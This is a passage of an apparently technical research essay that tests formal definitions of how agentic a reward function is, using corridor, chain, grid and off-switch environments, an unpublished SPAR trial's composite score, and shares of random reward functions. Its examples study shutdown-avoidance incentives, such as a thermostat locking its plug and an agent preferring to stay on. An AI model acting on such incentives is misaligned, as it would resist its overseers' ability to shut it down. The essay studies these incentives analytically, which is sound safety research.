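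Varying the size of an example shows whether a verdict depends on an arbitrary detail of how the example was built. Orseau and colleagues' definition does well on this test. For a prize corridor that takes n steps, it gives a probability of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + n + 1) that the system is an agent, which is 0.5 for one step, 0.57 for two, 0.84 for five and 0.99 for ten. The probability first exceeds 0.5 at two steps, so the verdict becomes "agentic" at the same length at which the next reward stops being enough.

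Varying γ requires more care because it can change what the agent should do. Locking the plug is not optimal for the thermostat when γ is below two-thirds, so the label may have to change as well. The shaped corridor's rewards also depend on γ. If γ is raised to 0.99 but these rewards are not recomputed, the shaped corridor no longer represents the same preferences as the prize corridor, and a difference between the verdicts on the two corridors is uninformative.

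### A trial on chains and grids

A participant in the SPAR project tested a graded definition in 2026. The trial is unpublished, but its results are in the participant's working notes, *Implementation*. *References*, a page on the same website, lists Skalse as the mentor and co-author of the participant's work on the project.

The trial used four chains, where the agent can typically stay or advance, and three grids, where it can move in four directions. Rewards differ within each group. In the "terminal" chain and the "goal" grid, most states give no reward, while the "dense" chain and the "cliff" grid give feedback in almost every state.

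The participant's shaping check tested two scores, "control advantage" and "one-step recovery", and both passed. Neither is part of the composite score that the trial uses to rank the environments. Most of the composite would probably pass too, since it appears to use advantages and differences between value functions, which shaping doesn't affect.

To four decimal places, the seven composite scores fit this formula:

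composite = 0.4 E + 0.2 G + 0.2 V + 0.2 I

E is empowerment, G is a normalised advantage gap (roughly, how clearly the best action stands out), V measures how much values vary between states, and I is a difference in mutual information, rescaled and capped at 1. A second composite in the notes, which uses a different normalisation, fits 0.5 E + 0.25 G + 0.25 V, the same formula without the mutual information term.

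| Environment | Composite | Part from empowerment | Remainder | Second composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, goal | 0.6025 | 0.296 | 0.306 | 0.5208 |
| Grid, cliff | 0.5818 | 0.296 | 0.286 | 0.4773 |
| Grid, local | 0.5730 | 0.296 | 0.277 | 0.4970 |
| Chain, dense | 0.5308 | 0.200 | 0.331 | 0.4493 |
| Chain, progress | 0.5216 | 0.200 | 0.322 | 0.4020 |
| Chain, lottery | 0.4890 | 0.200 | 0.289 | 0.4100 |
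| Chain, terminal | 0.4887 | 0.200 | 0.289 | 0.4100 |

All the grids outrank all the chains because empowerment is the same within each group and higher for grids. It adds almost 0.1 more to each grid's score than to each chain's, and the rest of the score varies by less than that across all the grids and chains. Without empowerment, the dense and progress chains would outrank all three grids.

*Implementation* treats the result as a success because it shows that grids are more agentic "independent of the specific reward function provided". But the project aims to define how agentic a *reward function* is, and a score that depends mostly on how many directions an agent can move in doesn't do that. The participant had also argued in *Joar questions* that a definition should ignore the environment, but this one mostly measures the environment.

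Comparisons within a group are more informative, because only the reward differs. The dense chain scores 0.042 higher than the terminal chain. Most people would probably expect the reverse, since an agent that gets feedback at almost every step has less need to plan. *Implementation* attributes the difference to the clearer signal from dense rewards, as measured by a score based on STARC. But that score isn't in the formula, and about three-quarters of the difference comes from the advantage gap. On the grids, the sparse goal reward scores highest, so the composite doesn't consistently rate either sparse or dense rewards as more agentic.

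The second composite reverses the order of the cliff and local grids and moves the progress chain from second among the chains to last. This happens because the cliff grid and the progress chain have the largest differences in mutual information, so their scores fall the most when the formula leaves out that component. When a ranking is this sensitive to one component, there should be an independent reason for including it, and labels set in advance would have provided a way to test that choice. But with seven environments and four components, weights that fit the labels would be easy to find, so the weights would also need testing on new environments.

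### Random reward functions

Definitions can also be checked without labels by asking Skalse's question about what share of random reward functions are agentic. The answer depends on the environment and the distribution over rewards. The off-switch environment is small enough to calculate the share exactly. Suppose again that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that γ = 0.9.

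As in the discussion of POWER, the hub is the better choice under 72.5% of these reward functions. Depth with the worst reference policy also depends on whether entering the hub would still be better than switching off if the agent then went to the worst room. Let u be the reward per step in the off state, h the reward for entering the hub, and w the reward per step in the worst room. Switching off is worth 10u, and entering the hub and then going to the worst room is worth h + 9w. Because u is uniform, the probability that the hub is still better is the average of (h + 9w)/10. The average of h is 0.5 and the average of w is 0.25, so the probability is 27.5%.

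| Candidate | Share of random reward functions it calls agentic |
|---|---|
| Both versions of sparsity | 0% |
| Depth, random reference policy | 22.5% |
| Lookahead depth | about 32% |
| Depth, worst reference policy | 45% |
| POWER, both versions of Xu, Ngo and Soto's score, Orseau and colleagues' probability, both versions of MEG | 72.5% |
| Causal test, positive empowerment | 100% |

Candidates that agree on all eight labelled examples can still disagree about more than a quarter of random reward functions. Depth with the worst reference policy classifies 45% as agentic, while the other two candidates with perfect totals classify 72.5% as agentic. They disagree when the hub is the better choice even if the agent then picks the worst room, as with a reward of 1 per step in every room. This reward gives the agent a reason to stay on, but the agent needs no plan because any room will do.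 None of the eight examples gives a reason to stay on without requiring a plan, so such a reward function would be a useful addition to the set.

Two of the candidates in the table, sparsity and the causal test, cannot distinguish between random reward functions in this environment. Sparsity classifies none of them as agentic, because random rewards are almost never zero. The causal test classifies all of them as agentic, because swapping the two actions at the start always changes the best choice. There is no correct share to compare the other candidates with, because nobody has labelled the random functions.

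The share of reward functions that are agentic also depends on the assumptions. With ten rooms instead of three, 74% are agentic under depth with the worst reference policy. With three rooms and γ = 0.5, the share is only 25%. If each state had a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gave 0, about 95% of reward functions would give no reward after the start, and for those no policy would be better than any other.

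In larger environments, researchers would have to estimate the share by sampling. With 1,000 random reward functions, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 7 points with 50 functions.

The trial in *Implementation* used 50 random environments for each combination of size and reward distribution. It did not estimate a share, since the composite has no cut-off, but it computed some of the components. When the number of states rose from five to ten, the normalised variation in values fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 for all three reward distributions. According to the notes, this is a decrease in agency, because good behaviour becomes harder to find. A simpler explanation is that random transitions lead to a mixture of many states, so the states' values become more alike as environments grow. Difficulty in finding good behaviour would be a poor measure of agency in any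 case, as the effective horizon showed.

According to the notes, differences in transitions rather than rewards account for less than 40% of a score's variation among random environments in five of the six combinations, and for 67% in the other. But among the seven hand-built environments, the division into chains and grids accounts for about 85% of the variation in the composite. The difference is probably because random environments of the same size resemble each other much more than a chain resembles a grid. A definition can therefore seem sensitive to rewards in random environments even when its ranking of environments that people design depends mostly on the transitions.

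The share that Kapelko calculates, (2ε/M)ⁿ, is tiny because it measures a small box around one ideal function in a space with n dimensions, and each additional dimension multiplies the share by 2ε/M. If 2ε/M = 0.01, adding ten states that the agent can never reach would divide the share by 10²⁰ without changing any preference. The share of reward functions that favour the hub would stay at 72.5%, because whether a function favours the hub depends on a comparison of two returns, which unreachable states don't affect.

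Kapelko's choice of ε makes the share even smaller. Kapelko takes ε from a theorem about how large a neural network must be to approximate a function with a given accuracy. For a network with 20 layers and ten billion parameters, Kapelko gets ε = 10⁻³⁶⁰ and concludes that the share will shrink further as models become more capable. But a network's accuracy in approximating the ideal function has no bearing on how many reward functions are agentic. Kapelko concedes that the result probably reflects the difficulty of filling any volume in high dimensions, and also expects agency to emerge often in training because the ideal function is supposed to be easy to learn. If so, a small share doesn't make agentic functions unlikely in practice.

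### What to do after a mismatch

When a definition's verdict differs from the label, a researcher can change the definition, change the label, split the concept in two, or restrict the definition to a narrower domain. Researchers may keep revising a definition for years, as happened with actual causation. Halpern and Pearl published a formal definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, after Hopkins and Pearl found an example where it seemed to give the wrong answer. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again and argued that the new version gives more reasonable results than both earlier ones.

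Sometimes a definition disagrees with a label because the example is ambiguous. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, examined several apparent counterexamples and found that each description fitted two stories about which people have different intuitions. Adding variables to the model separated the stories, so the definition did not need to change. The lever example is similarly ambiguous, because some definitions classify the lever differently if the state records its position. Anyone who uses it as a counterexample should first say which version they mean. This kind of defense is risky, however, because a defender can always add details until the verdict matches the label.

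Beckers objects to revising definitions one counterexample at a time, because "there are too many examples and even more intuitions". Beckers instead starts from the principle that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Combining six formal versions of "sufficient" with two of "necessary" gives twelve definitions. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, and another did better on the examples than any of Halpern and Pearl's definitions.

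The same approach would suit definitions based on planning. An agent that looks k steps ahead has to assign some value to what comes after. This value could be zero, or what the random, worst or best policy would earn. Listing all four options before testing any of them would show that the worst policy was one of several choices, and would encourage researchers to argue for it without relying on the labels.

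The shaped corridor, with its agentic label and its lookahead depth of only 1, shows what each kind of revision costs.

The change to the definition is to remove the effect of shaping before measuring depth. With the random reference policy, this reduces the total from seven to four. With the worst policy, it raises the total to eight, but the definition then misses the thermostat that locks its plug. A change can fix the original error and cause others, so one has to repeat the whole test after each change.

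Changing the label to "non-agentic" would give lookahead depth a perfect total. It would also give different labels to two reward functions that rank all policies identically, so every invariant definition would get at least one of them wrong. The same problem would arise for other examples, because this kind of shaping works on any reward function. Skalse's question was about preferences, and "agentic" would no longer describe them.

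Splitting the concept means using one term for preferences and another for the signal that a learner receives. A signal is far-sighted if the next reward is not enough to choose well. If the two concepts are really different, there should be examples of every combination, and there are:

| | Next reward is enough | Agent must look further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic preferences | shaped corridor | prize corridor |
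| Non-agentic preferences | button corridor | button corridor with a potential of 2 in cell 1 |

Restricting the domain would mean applying lookahead depth only to reward functions that nobody has shaped. This might work for a collection of simple, hand-written environments whose designers explain their rewards, but it would be much less useful for reward functions learned from human judgements. If Knox and colleagues are right, the usual method of learning these produces something close to the optimal advantage, which is also the reward in the shaped corridor. The restriction would then exclude the reward functions that Skalse most wants to classify.

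Splitting the concept seems the best choice here, because someone who wants to design rewards that are easy to learn from has good reason to care about the signal, while someone who wants to know whether an optimal agent would protect itself needs to know about the preferences. Lookahead depth can then remain as a description of signals, and the shaped corridor is no longer a counterexample to it. Lookahead depth still fails as a definition of agentic preferences, no matter how many of the other labels it matches.
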